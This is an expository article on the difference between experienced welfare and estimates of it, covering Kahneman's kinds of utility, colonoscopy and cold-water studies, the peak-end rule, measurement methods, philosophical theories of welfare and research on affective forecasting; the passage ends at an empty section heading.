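# The gap between experienced welfare and estimates of it

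## What is the difference between experienced welfare and an estimate of it?

Welfare is how well a life, or part of it, goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers also call it well-being, or what is good *for* a person, which can differ from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but may or may not be good for the giver. An estimate of welfare is any judgement about it, such as a forecast, a memory, a doctor's note or the output of a machine. People, hospitals and governments have to act on estimates because nobody can inspect another person's welfare directly, or their own future welfare at all.

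Suppose a woman has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. The day before, she expects pain of about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. During the half-hour procedure, her pain is mostly near 3 but rises to 7 for a few minutes. The nurse records it as mild. A week later she remembers it as a 5, and when the clinic invites her back some years later, she refuses. Her forecast, the nurse's note, her memory and her refusal each give a different indication of how the same half-hour felt to her.

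Researchers have collected each of these from real patients. In *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), 682 patients moved a marker on a screen every minute to show how much pain they were in. Once the sedatives had worn off, they rated the discomfort of the whole procedure. For a random half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The extra time was mildly uncomfortable, but it gave the procedure a gentler ending (final pain of 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5). The patients who got the extra time remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9), even though the extra time could only add discomfort.

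### Four kinds of utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin named most of the quantities discussed here in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Economists use "utility" to mean how good or bad an outcome is for someone, and Kahneman, a psychologist, thought the word covered several things.

*Experienced utility* is the felt quality of an experience, measured moment by moment and added up over time. A formal theory sets out when adding up is legitimate. The patients' minute-by-minute marker is an attempt to record experienced utility. *Predicted utility* is how good or bad a person expects an experience to be, like the 8 on the day before. *Remembered utility* is how good or bad she later judges it to have been. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in her choices, which an observer infers from actions such as throwing away the letter. Modern economics usually uses "utility" in this last sense.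 The first sense, felt pleasure and pain, goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism.

Decision utility needs to be separated from experienced utility because people don't always choose what would feel best. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock plainly hurts, but by the next morning he has forgotten it and is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters have equal decision utility for him despite their different experienced utility, so anyone who studied only his choices would conclude that the shock made no difference to him.

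An ordinary patient also decides whether to repeat a colonoscopy based on what she remembers of it. In the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, 45% of patients who ranked the procedure as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the mildest. Pain recorded in real time did not significantly predict who returned. The gentler ending had at most a small effect: 53% of patients who had it returned, compared with 48% of those who did not. Chance could explain this difference, though it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories.

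All four utilities belong to the person herself. The nurse's rating, a relative's opinion and a computer's score are estimates by an observer, so they are not among the four. We need a notation that covers them as well.

### The error, and the trouble with observing it

W is the welfare a subject actually has while living through something, and E is anyone's estimate of it. The error is E − W, so it is positive when the estimate is too high and negative when it is too low. The sign is easy to get wrong for pain, because a nurse who rates a patient's pain too low has rated the patient's welfare too high, which makes the error positive.

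Studies seldom measure W itself, so they compare two estimates. W cancels out of E₁ − E₂, leaving the difference between the two errors, which may be small because both estimates are good or because both are wrong in the same way. An earlier colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe is an example of shared error, at least if a longer stretch of pain is worse than a shorter one. Doctors' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated fairly well with the patients' own ratings (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because both largely ignored how long the procedure had lasted. Its length had almost no correlation with the patients' overall ratings (0.03) or with the doctors' views on whether a patient had needed more anaesthetic (0.05).

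### Bias, noise and two kinds of accuracy

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction on average, and *noise* is the scatter of errors around that average. The invented numbers below show four patients' welfare during a procedure, on a scale where 10 is best, and three sets of estimates of it. The nurse always errs by the same amount. The doctor errs in both directions. The hospital's computer system gives every patient the ward average.

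| | W | Nurse | Doctor | Ward average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Patient 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Patient 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean error (bias) | | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Pairs of patients in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which measures the noise. The nurse's mean squared error of 4 is all bias (2² + 0). The doctor's 6.5 and the ward average's 5 are all noise.

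The remedies differ too. If we know that the nurse's estimates run two points high, we can subtract two and get W exactly. We can't correct the doctor's estimates this way because his errors have no common direction, but averaging many independent judgements would reduce the noise. Averaging would not reduce the nurse's bias if the other nurses shared it.

The table also shows the difference between *absolute accuracy*, which is how close an estimate is to the level experienced, and *relative accuracy*, which is how well estimates track who has more or less welfare. The nurse ranks the patients perfectly even though all her levels are wrong. The ward average gets the overall level right but doesn't rank the patients. Which kind of accuracy matters depends on how the estimates are used. If there is one dose of painkiller and it should go to whoever is worst off, the nurse's ratings are enough.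 If the rule is to treat everybody below 5, she will miss Patient 2.

Real ratings of another person's welfare are usually accurate in some ways and wrong in others. In *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients*, 75 intensive care patients who could speak for themselves rated their pain, and nurses rated it too. The nurses' scores followed the patients' moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.55), so the nurses had some idea of who was in more pain. But they tended to underestimate how much pain the patients were in, since 33% of the patients' scores were 4 or higher, compared with 18% of the nurses'.

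Colonoscopy staff show a similar pattern. In *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy*, van Bokhorst, Geerlings and colleagues (2025) compared staff ratings of discomfort with the ratings of 243 patients on a five-point scale. Taking the patients' answers as the truth, the staff ratings were too low for 30% of patients and too high for 21%, which suggests a good deal of noise and some bias towards underrating. Staff underrated 49 of the 53 patients who reported moderate or severe discomfort, but some of this is expected, because even an unbiased but noisy rater will give most of the patients with the highest scores too low a rating. Better evidence of bias is that staff rated discomfort as moderate or worse for only 18 patients in all, compared with the 53 who rated it that way themselves. The patients' answers were also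 memories, though most of them filled in the form within two days.

### Error is not the same as chance

An estimate of someone's welfare can differ from what they experience even when the forecaster has made no error of judgement. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person's afternoon will have a welfare of 10 or 0. The correct estimate beforehand is 5, the average of the two, and it will be off by five points however the coin lands. A forecaster who estimates 10 has made an error of judgement, even if the coin lands well and the estimate turns out to match by luck.

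A forecast should estimate expected welfare, which is the average of the possible values of W, weighted by their probabilities on the evidence available at the time. Only a run of cases can show whether a forecaster does this accurately. If the afternoons rated at 5 average 5, the estimates were unbiased, even if individual results varied widely. More information could still improve them, since someone who knew how the coin would land would say 10 or 0 and be right each time. Once the coin has landed, the target is the actual W, so an observer who sees a wretched afternoon and still rates it 5 is wrong.

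Thorndal, Schelde-Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *Colon capsule endoscopy compared with conventional colonoscopy in patients with colonic diverticulitis*, asked Danish patients how much discomfort they expected and later how much they had had, on a scale up to 100. For colonoscopy, the median forecast was 95 and the median report was 94, but the gap between forecast and report varied a lot from patient to patient, with the middle half of the gaps spread over 46 points. Some of that spread is presumably due to poor judgement and some to luck that no patient could have foreseen, and we can't tell from the figures how much is due to each.

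Luck is much less likely to explain the gap between forecast and report in the trial's other group, who swallowed a capsule containing a camera. Their median forecast was 28 and their median report was 75. Good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across a group, so a gap that large suggests bias. However, only 83 patients across both groups answered the questionnaires, a little over half of those who had their assigned examination, and their later answers also came from memory.

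### What three theories of welfare make of the gap

So far W has mostly meant pain or its absence, and almost any theory of welfare counts a patient's pain as bad for her. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience a relevant standard, and they say that this does not cover every human outcome. Philosophers give three main answers to the question of what else belongs in W.

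*Hedonism* is the view that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the subject experiences the thing that everyone else estimates. Her forecast and her memory can still be wrong, and in Bentham's version, which values an experience by its intensity and duration, a memory that leaves out duration is wrong by definition. But during the experience she has the most direct access to W that anyone can have, and no hidden facts could overturn it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was in a machine. If hedonism is right, a user who thinks her life is going splendidly is correct. Many people feel that she is badly mistaken, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating that reaction as a quick refutation.

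*Desire theories* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. She wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so on the machine E is far above W, and she cannot discover this by attending to her feelings. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that the standard form of the view requires only that the desired thing happen. The subject need not feel fulfilled or even find out, so someone whose spouse has a secret affair is worse off than she believes. In a case due to Derek Parfit, a man meets a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, strongly wants him to recover, and never learns that he did. The same reasoning implies that the recovery made the man's own life go better, which is hard to believe. Desire theorists can answer that a fulfilled desire counts only if the subject is aware of it. The subject could then judge W for herself,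 but an undiscovered affair would do the deceived spouse no harm. Heathwood notes that some philosophers prefer to accept that the stranger's recovery benefits the man. On other versions, welfare depends on what a person *would* want if she knew all the facts, so even her present wishes are only evidence about her welfare.

Desire theories also help explain how economists came to rely so heavily on choices. Arthur Pigou, an early welfare economist, believed that welfare consists of states of mind and used desires, expressed in money, as an indirect measure of them. In the notation above, he used preferences as E. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as W itself. For anyone who does this and infers preferences directly from choices, the example of the man with the toasters poses no problem.

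*Objective list theories* hold that some things are good for a person besides pleasant experience and satisfied desire, usually including knowledge and friendship. A person can be wrong about her own welfare here too, because what she takes for knowledge may be false and the person she takes for a friend may not be one. She can also be wrong about what belongs on the list, and think her life is going well when it lacks something good for her that she neither enjoys nor wants. Critics find this elitist. Some theorists respond with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them, so her attitudes partly determine W. On any of these versions, a well-informed outsider could in principle estimate her welfare better than she does. That would not by itself entitle the outsider to interfere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone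 can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and also a strict rule against running their lives for them.

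## How can experienced welfare be measured?

To show that an estimate of welfare is wrong, researchers need some measure of the welfare itself. They have tried hardest to measure two parts of it, pleasure and pain. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure over time, so that the area under the curve between any two times gave the amount of happiness in that period. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues returned to this idea and worked out what would have to be true for the area to be a valid measure of happiness.

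### Adding up the moments

They start from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a single moment feels to the person living it. She reports it on a scale whose zero is a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The record of instant utility through an episode is its *utility profile*, and the value of the whole profile is its *total utility*, which plays the part of W. Three assumptions connect the moments to the total:

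1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Making any moment better never makes the episode worse.
3. If an episode has two parts, replacing one part with a better one makes the whole better, whatever the other part is like.

Given a technical condition about continuity, anyone who accepts all three must rank episodes by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

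where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that turns each reported number into the weight that the moment carries. It is zero for neutral moments and never falls as u rises. If equal steps on the reporting scale are equal steps in feeling, v drops out, and total utility is just the reported numbers added up over time.

Kahneman and colleagues defend the third assumption by saying that they add up feelings, not activities. A long afternoon walk may be a pleasure after a morning at a desk and a misery after a morning of tennis, so the value of the afternoon seems to depend on the morning. But if the tennis has tired the walker, her tiredness already lowers her ratings during the walk.

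It is harder to accept that order makes no difference. A year that begins in misery and ends in contentment has the same total as a year with the same moments in reverse, yet many people would much rather have the first. Anyone who agrees with them must either reject one of the assumptions or hold that the shape of a life affects welfare apart from how its moments feel.

Suppose one patient has two procedures and rates her pain from 0 to 10. Procedure A lasts eight minutes, and the first eight minutes of procedure B are identical to it.

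| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 minutes | 3 | 3 |
| Next 4 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Next 2 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| Next 10 minutes | (over) | 4 |
| Last 2 minutes | (over) | 2 |
| Total pain (rating × minutes) | 42 | 86 |
| Average of worst and final ratings | 8 | 5 |

B is worse than A so long as the extra twelve minutes count as painful at all, because it contains everything in A and then more pain. (The bottom row becomes important when we get to memory.)

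Other comparisons depend on v. Ten minutes at 2 come to 20, and two minutes at 8 come to 16, so the longer, milder pain is worse by the plain sum. But if a pain she marks as 8 is more than five times as bad as one she marks as 2, the order reverses. The proof guarantees that a suitable v exists for anyone who accepts the assumptions, but we can't work out v from the patient's ratings alone.

By this sum, if one hour of pleasure leads to ten hours of discomfort, the experience as a whole is good only if the pleasure was on average more than ten times as intense as the discomfort, after applying v to both. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction give too little weight to how long the pleasure and the discomfort last.

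### When the sum can mislead

The sum is right only if the ratings cover everything the person feels. A colonoscopy patient who moves a pain marker may also feel fear or relief, which the marker doesn't record. A guest who rates her happiness at a party may report only how much she is enjoying the party and leave out her worry about a medical result.

The episode also needs a clear end. People look forward to a party for a week and remember it for years, and those feelings are part of what the party did for them. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by letting one outcome consist of several separate stretches, such as a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of showing slides. But it is hard to know where to stop, because a colonoscopy may lead to a year of relief or a year of treatment. If we keep extending the period to include such effects, we eventually have to measure a whole life,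 which nobody has done. A sum over half an hour measures how that half-hour felt, but it measures how much better or worse off the procedure left the patient only if the procedure made no difference to how she felt at other times, which may be true of very few episodes.

Finally, a rating of 6 must stand for the same feeling in every episode being compared. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this probably doesn't hold when the situations are radically different, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

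### Asking at the time, or a day later

Patients can move a marker every minute during a short procedure, but for ordinary life researchers use *experience sampling*, asking people at many random moments how they feel right now. The National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person wears an electronic device for, say, a week and answers a brief survey whenever it prompts her.

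If the prompts come at random, every waking minute has the same chance of selection. Long activities then count for more than short ones, as the theory requires, and the average rating multiplied by the hours awake estimates total utility. The method works well for moods and activities that fill much of the week but badly for brief, intense events. A ten-minute panic takes up about 1% of a sixteen-hour day, so six random prompts would miss it about 94% of the time. People also ignore some prompts, and probably not at random, since someone is unlikely to stop during a quarrel to fill in a survey. The method is also expensive and tiresome, which limits who will take part.

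Kahneman and four colleagues introduced the *day reconstruction method* as a less burdensome alternative in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). They asked 909 employed women to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each from 0 to 6. The original questionnaire takes 45 to 75 minutes, according to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*. The questionnaire records how long each episode lasted as well as how it felt, so researchers can calculate a total for the day.

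The women gave their highest positive ratings to intimate relations (5.10), followed by socialising (4.59), The Washington Times (2004) reported. Yet *New method measures emotional quality of daily experience* (2004), a summary from the University of Michigan, reports that they spent 11.5 hours, most of their waking day, on work, housework and commuting, the activities they enjoyed least. These averages show how people feel during an activity, but not how much of that feeling the activity caused, because someone who commutes at seven in the morning might feel flat at that hour anyway.

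Day reconstruction still relies on memory, but only of the day before. Dockray and colleagues compared the method with ratings that 94 working women made at the time. *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect* reports that they found the same average happiness with both methods at almost all times of day, and that women who scored higher on one method tended to score higher on the other (correlations of 0.58 to 0.90, after a correction for unreliable measurement).

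*A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* offers weaker support for day reconstruction, based on two studies that used both methods on the same moments. The methods agreed closely on average feelings in a given situation, but quite poorly on how one person's feelings differed between moments. There was also some evidence that reconstructed ratings depend more on how pleasant people expect a situation to be, so a woman who thinks of dinner with friends as fun may rate yesterday's dinner as fun even if it was dull. Day reconstruction is therefore reasonable for measuring how a large group feels while commuting, but poor for finding out whether one woman's commute on Tuesday felt worse than her lunch.

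Asking people a single question about their life as a whole is cheaper than either method. But Hudson, Anusic and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparing the reliability and validity of global self-report measures of subjective well-being* that several scholars have argued that people answer such questions by taking shortcuts, such as consulting their current mood.

### Memory as an estimate

Remembered utility is another estimate, which we can compare with the total of moment-by-moment experience. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues made this comparison with cold water in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993). Thirty-two male students each went through two trials. In the short trial, the student held one hand in water at 14 °C, which is moderately painful, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the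 experimenter warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. The order of the trials varied between students. Each student expected a third trial, and the experimenter let him choose which of the first two to repeat.

The students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, their discomfort was about the same in both trials (8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one). During the extra half-minute, it fell by an average of 2.65 points, but they were still uncomfortable. The long trial thus contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it. Among the 21 who had felt clear relief as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. The experimenters then repeated the study without the dial, in case the ratings had drawn attention to the ending, and 24 of 37 new participants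 chose the long trial.

These samples are small, but anyone trying to minimise pain would never have chosen the long trial. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, although six thought the long trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. Their choices correlated strongly with which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable (0.80) and only weakly with which they thought had lasted longer (0.16). *Back to Bentham?* reports that when people compare two such profiles side by side as hypothetical cases, they almost always avoid the one with extra pain. So people think duration matters, but they tend to leave it out when they judge from memory.

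The choices fit the *peak-end rule*, under which people's memory of an episode reflects the average of its most intense moment and its final moment. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that an episode's length has little or no effect of its own on how people remember it. In the table above, the peak-end rule gives 8 for procedure A and 5 for procedure B, so it predicts that the patient will remember B as milder, although B involved about twice as much pain.

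Research with short films suggests that people ignore duration even when they are asked to consider the total. Ratings alone leave this unclear because people may misunderstand the question. Someone who rates her "overall discomfort" as 4 out of 10 may mean that a typical moment was a 4, whatever the length. Fredrickson and Kahneman first showed people plotless clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), in versions of about 45 seconds and two minutes. The average of peak and end correlated well with viewers' later ratings (0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones), and duration added almost nothing. In a second study, they asked viewers to help choose clips for a future audience that would keep the total unpleasantness as low as possible. Duration should matter a great deal for that task, but it had no effect on how the viewers ranked the clips.

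Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in 1996 among patients in Toronto whose colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The average of patients' worst pain and their pain in the last three minutes had a correlation of 0.67 with the total pain they remembered, while the procedure's duration had almost none.

The later trial by Redelmeier and colleagues provides better evidence about endings because it randomly assigned which patients got the extra, milder minutes. Those patients' final pain was 0.8 points lower than the other patients'. If the worst moments were equally bad in both groups, the peak-end rule predicts that remembered pain would be lower by half that amount, or 0.4 points. It was 0.5 points lower. Patients who got the extra minutes also ranked the procedure as less unpleasant on a list of eight experiences, where 8 was the worst, with an average rank of 4.1 against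 4.6. The gentler ending had about the effect that the rule predicts, but the effect was small.

These results don't show that only the peak and the end count. A memory that reflected the plain average of all the moments would also ignore duration, and it would also favour B in the table (4.3 against 5.25). The cold-water experimenters think duration will matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected, and they suspect that the first moments sometimes dominate. The experiments also used short episodes that people could only watch or endure, and memories of a job or a marriage may work differently. But Moeck and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between momentary and recalled feelings in daily life.

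If people's overall judgments of past episodes are wrong mainly because they leave out duration, we can partly correct them. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough estimate of the total welfare experienced.

### Does the remembered life matter too?

Although memory has so far seemed an unreliable measure of experience, people also live with their memories, often for far longer than the experience lasted. One could therefore argue that a good memory is worth some extra pain.

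Total utility can account for part of this reply, since remembering is itself an experience. Three extra minutes of pain at level 2 add 6 to the total, but if the gentler memory later saves the patient ten minutes of dread at level 1, she suffers less overall. The sum should therefore cover the time after she leaves the clinic, including those ten minutes.

In a 2010 talk, Kahneman described a man who had been enjoying a recording of a symphony until a dreadful screech at the end, which the man said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman argued that it had ruined only the memory, because the man had already had the music. He also asked his audience whether they would still choose the same holiday if they knew they would afterwards lose all their photographs and all memory of it. Anyone who would choose differently seems to want something from a holiday besides the sum of its moments.

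Doctors face a practical version of this problem. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure, but that patients who had tried it with and without the extra pain would generally prefer to repeat the longer version. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) treats the case as a moral problem for doctors, but in *Preferring more pain to less*, Perrett (1999) argues that it poses no serious ethical dilemma.

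The cold-water experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem for the importance of the remembered life. Most of the students wrongly believed that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. They did not say that they had accepted more pain for the sake of a better memory. People can reasonably care about their memories, but a choice based on a mistake about how much something hurt is poor evidence that they do.

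### Can people be wrong about what they feel now?

Ratings made in the moment avoid errors of memory, but a person still has to judge what she is feeling. In *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007), the philosopher Dan Haybron describes living with a refrigerator that whines. After a while you stop noticing the noise. When the motor cuts out, you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling your experience all along. Haybron thinks that stress and low-level anxiety can escape notice in the same way, so a person who has been tense for months may sincerely report that she feels fine.

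Another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, goes further in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). He argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience even when they attend to it carefully. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward, finds no anger and sincerely denies it, but he is wrong, because her reading of his face is more accurate than his introspection.

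A defender of self-reports can answer that a noise isn't unpleasant until somebody notices it, and that a man's face can show anger he doesn't feel. If so, the reports were right about experience. The relief when the refrigerator stops suggests that something unpleasant came before it, but silence might be pleasant in its own right. Doubts about self-reports are strongest for faint or constant background feelings. It is much harder to believe that a patient could be wrong about whether a sharp pain hurts.

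Kahneman and colleagues suggest supplementing reports with physical signs, such as subtle facial expressions, and relying on what the measures have in common. This should help catch some errors, including Schwitzgebel's. The method still depends partly on self-reports, because researchers first learned which expressions go with pain partly from people who said they were in pain.

### What the numbers mean

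A report may also be sincere and accurate but hard to interpret. Suppose the worst pain a woman has ever had is a broken finger, and she rates her migraines at 8 out of 10. Then she has a kidney stone, which hurts more than the broken finger did, and afterwards she rates her migraines at 5. Her ratings have improved by three points, but her migraines feel the same as before. This is *scale recalibration*, in which the same number comes to stand for a different feeling.

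Her ratings would look the same if she had adapted to the migraines and they now hurt less. Researchers sometimes try to distinguish recalibration from adaptation by asking people to rate their earlier state again on the scale as they use it now, but the new rating relies on memory. The same difficulty arises when disabled people report good lives, since some suspect that recalibration partly explains those reports.

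Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral point offers some protection against changes in how people use a rating scale. If you put one hand in a bucket of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands, and the researchers argue that people can use it to match experiences across time and even between people. If they are right, a move from unpleasant days to pleasant ones is a real improvement even if the scale has stretched. But the steps above and below neutral may still differ in size from one time or person to another.

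The difficulty of measuring experienced welfare matters most when we compare two people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), the economist Lionel Robbins retold a story in which an official in India explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim but could think of no observation that would disprove it. He concluded that we treat people as equally capable of satisfaction on ethical grounds, not scientific ones.

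John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in 1955 that we make such comparisons every day by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, and that we can defend them as we defend other beliefs about things we can't observe. If two people are alike in behaviour and everything else we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one feels ten times as much as the other. When people differ, for example in upbringing or physiology, we can try to find out how those differences affect feeling.

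Some of the evidence in *Back to Bentham?* supports Harsanyi. Different people's ratings rise in much the same way with the strength of an electric shock or the sweetness of a drink. In the Toronto study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute while the patients gave no ratings. The average of the peak and end of the observer's estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' later evaluations. This would be surprising if each patient's scale were unrelated to everyone else's.

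The evidence does not fully answer Robbins, however. If every pain were twice as intense for one man as for another, and each man used 10 for the worst pain he could imagine, their ratings could rise in exactly the same way as the shocks grew stronger. An observer might also give them the same scores. To rule out such a difference, we have to rely on Harsanyi's presumption that people who are alike in other ways feel alike.

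### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparison is between two experiences that one person has close together, where the second contains everything bad in the first, plus more. If a student's hand still hurt during the last half-minute of the long cold-water trial, that trial was worse for him than the short one. This conclusion depends only on his being right that his hand still hurt, not on how we convert his ratings or what anyone else means by an 8.

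Randomised comparisons between large groups are nearly as reliable. Some colonoscopy patients surely rate mild pain high and others rate severe pain low, but randomisation spreads both kinds of patient roughly evenly across the two groups. A clear difference in average ratings probably reflects a difference in feeling, as long as the treatment has not changed how patients use the scale.

Weighing a short, sharp pain against a long, mild one is more doubtful, even for one person, because the answer can depend on v. Comparing a person's ratings before and after a major change in her life is riskier still, because the change may have altered how she uses the scale. Comparisons between groups that differ for reasons other than chance, such as two countries, need Harsanyi's presumption, which is weaker the less alike the people are. We could say that one person's total is twice another's only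 if we knew that the two people share a zero and a unit and had the right v for each of them, and no existing method can establish this.

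## How well do people predict their own welfare?

People predict their own welfare whenever they decide whether to take a job, get married or have an operation. Researchers can check such forecasts more easily than most estimates of welfare, because the forecast and the later rating come from the same person, often on the same scale. Psychologists have checked the forecasts of many groups, including football fans, voters and students waiting for exam results. In most of the early studies, people overestimated how happy good events would make them and how unhappy bad events would make them.

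*Impact bias* is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. It differs from general optimism, which leads people to forecast too much welfare whatever happens. Someone with impact bias forecasts too much welfare after a promotion and too little after a divorce. These errors may cancel out on average, but she will still work too hard for the promotion and fear the divorce too much.

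### Focalism and immune neglect

Psychologists have proposed two main causes. *Focalism* means thinking only about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. A student who imagines her college losing a big football match pictures the match, but by the following Wednesday she will also have classes, meals and friends to think about. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench et al., 2012) describes an earlier study in which fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about it. Fans who first considered how they would spend their time after the match made less extreme forecasts, but still overestimated the effect.

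*Immune neglect* means overlooking one's own capacity to cope. After a rejection, people tend to decide that the job was dull or the interviewer was a fool, and they feel better. They do this largely without noticing, so they leave it out of their forecasts. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested the idea in 1998 by turning students down for a job. Some students knew that one person would make the decision, and others knew that a panel had to agree. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss, and ten minutes after the rejection the students with a single judge felt less bad than those with a panel. Yet the two groups had predicted that they would feel equally bad. Focalism can't easily explain the result, because both groups faced the same rejection and had the same other things to think about.

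### Does the wording create the bias?

Levine and colleagues accept that focalism exists but argue that researchers' questions make the bias look larger than it is. In a typical study, a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has won an election, and then asks how happy they will feel in general. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to mean "How happy will you feel about the result?" If so, people forecast their feelings about the result but later report their happiness in general.

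In one study, 394 American students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election forecast how happy they would be after the result. Among students who later rated their happiness in general, both camps' forecasts had been too extreme. Students who rated their happiness about the result had forecast it well. McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. In a second study, at least three-quarters of students said they had taken the general forecasting question to be about the election.

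In an experiment with exam grades, students predicted their happiness more accurately when the question was clearer. All of them predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after getting their grade. Half first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made clear that the general question was about something else. Most of the students then did worse than they had hoped. Among these students, those who hadn't answered the extra questions had predicted a happiness of 4.4 out of 9 and reported 6.4. Those who had answered them predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the error.

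Levine and colleagues combined the results of 84 earlier studies. When people rated their general feelings some time after an event, their forecasts of those feelings had been too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations, a large error. When they rated their feelings about the event itself, the error was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and about zero immediately after the event.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, replied that this analysis had left out studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified others, and combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. By their recalculation, forecasts of feelings about an event were too extreme by 0.53 standard deviations after a delay, and by 0.35 to 0.50 immediately afterwards. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) report these figures in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead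 and Alive*, but dispute them. They add that, on either set of figures, people forecast their general feelings less accurately than their feelings about an event. Each disputed figure rests on only seven studies, so neither side's figures are secure.

The second paper by Levine and colleagues also contains a new experiment on how fast feelings fade. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.9 out of 9. People who read the whole article and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.3, which was not significantly lower. Others read it and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before rating their feelings, and they averaged 2.9. The predictions were roughly accurate for feelings right after reading but too high for feelings after two minutes of distraction.

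Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel in general, which is the forecast that matters most for experienced welfare. Suppose that thinking about a lost election lowers a voter's mood by 4 points, and that a week later she thinks about it for a tenth of her waking hours. The defeat lowers her average mood that day by 0.4 points. If she predicted a 4-point drop, she was right about how she would feel while thinking about the defeat, but she overestimated its effect on her day by a factor of ten. Survey wording may encourage this mistake, but a person could make it just as easily when she asks herself how she would feel if she lost her job.

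### Levels and rankings

These studies all measure absolute accuracy. Forecasters may still get the order right, like the nurse whose ratings were always two points too high. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 forecasting studies and concluded that people were less bad at forecasting than the literature had suggested. Forecasts were poor in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms, since people who expected to feel better than others generally did.

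People's forecasts of their feelings are often only weakly correlated with how they later feel. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis was 0.28, so forecasts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in later feelings. Levine and colleagues' own election study found a correlation of 0.89 for feelings about the result, but it pooled the supporters of both candidates, so much of that figure probably reflects Obama's supporters being happier about his victory than McCain's were. For feelings about an exam grade, the correlation was 0.31.

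### Ordinary days

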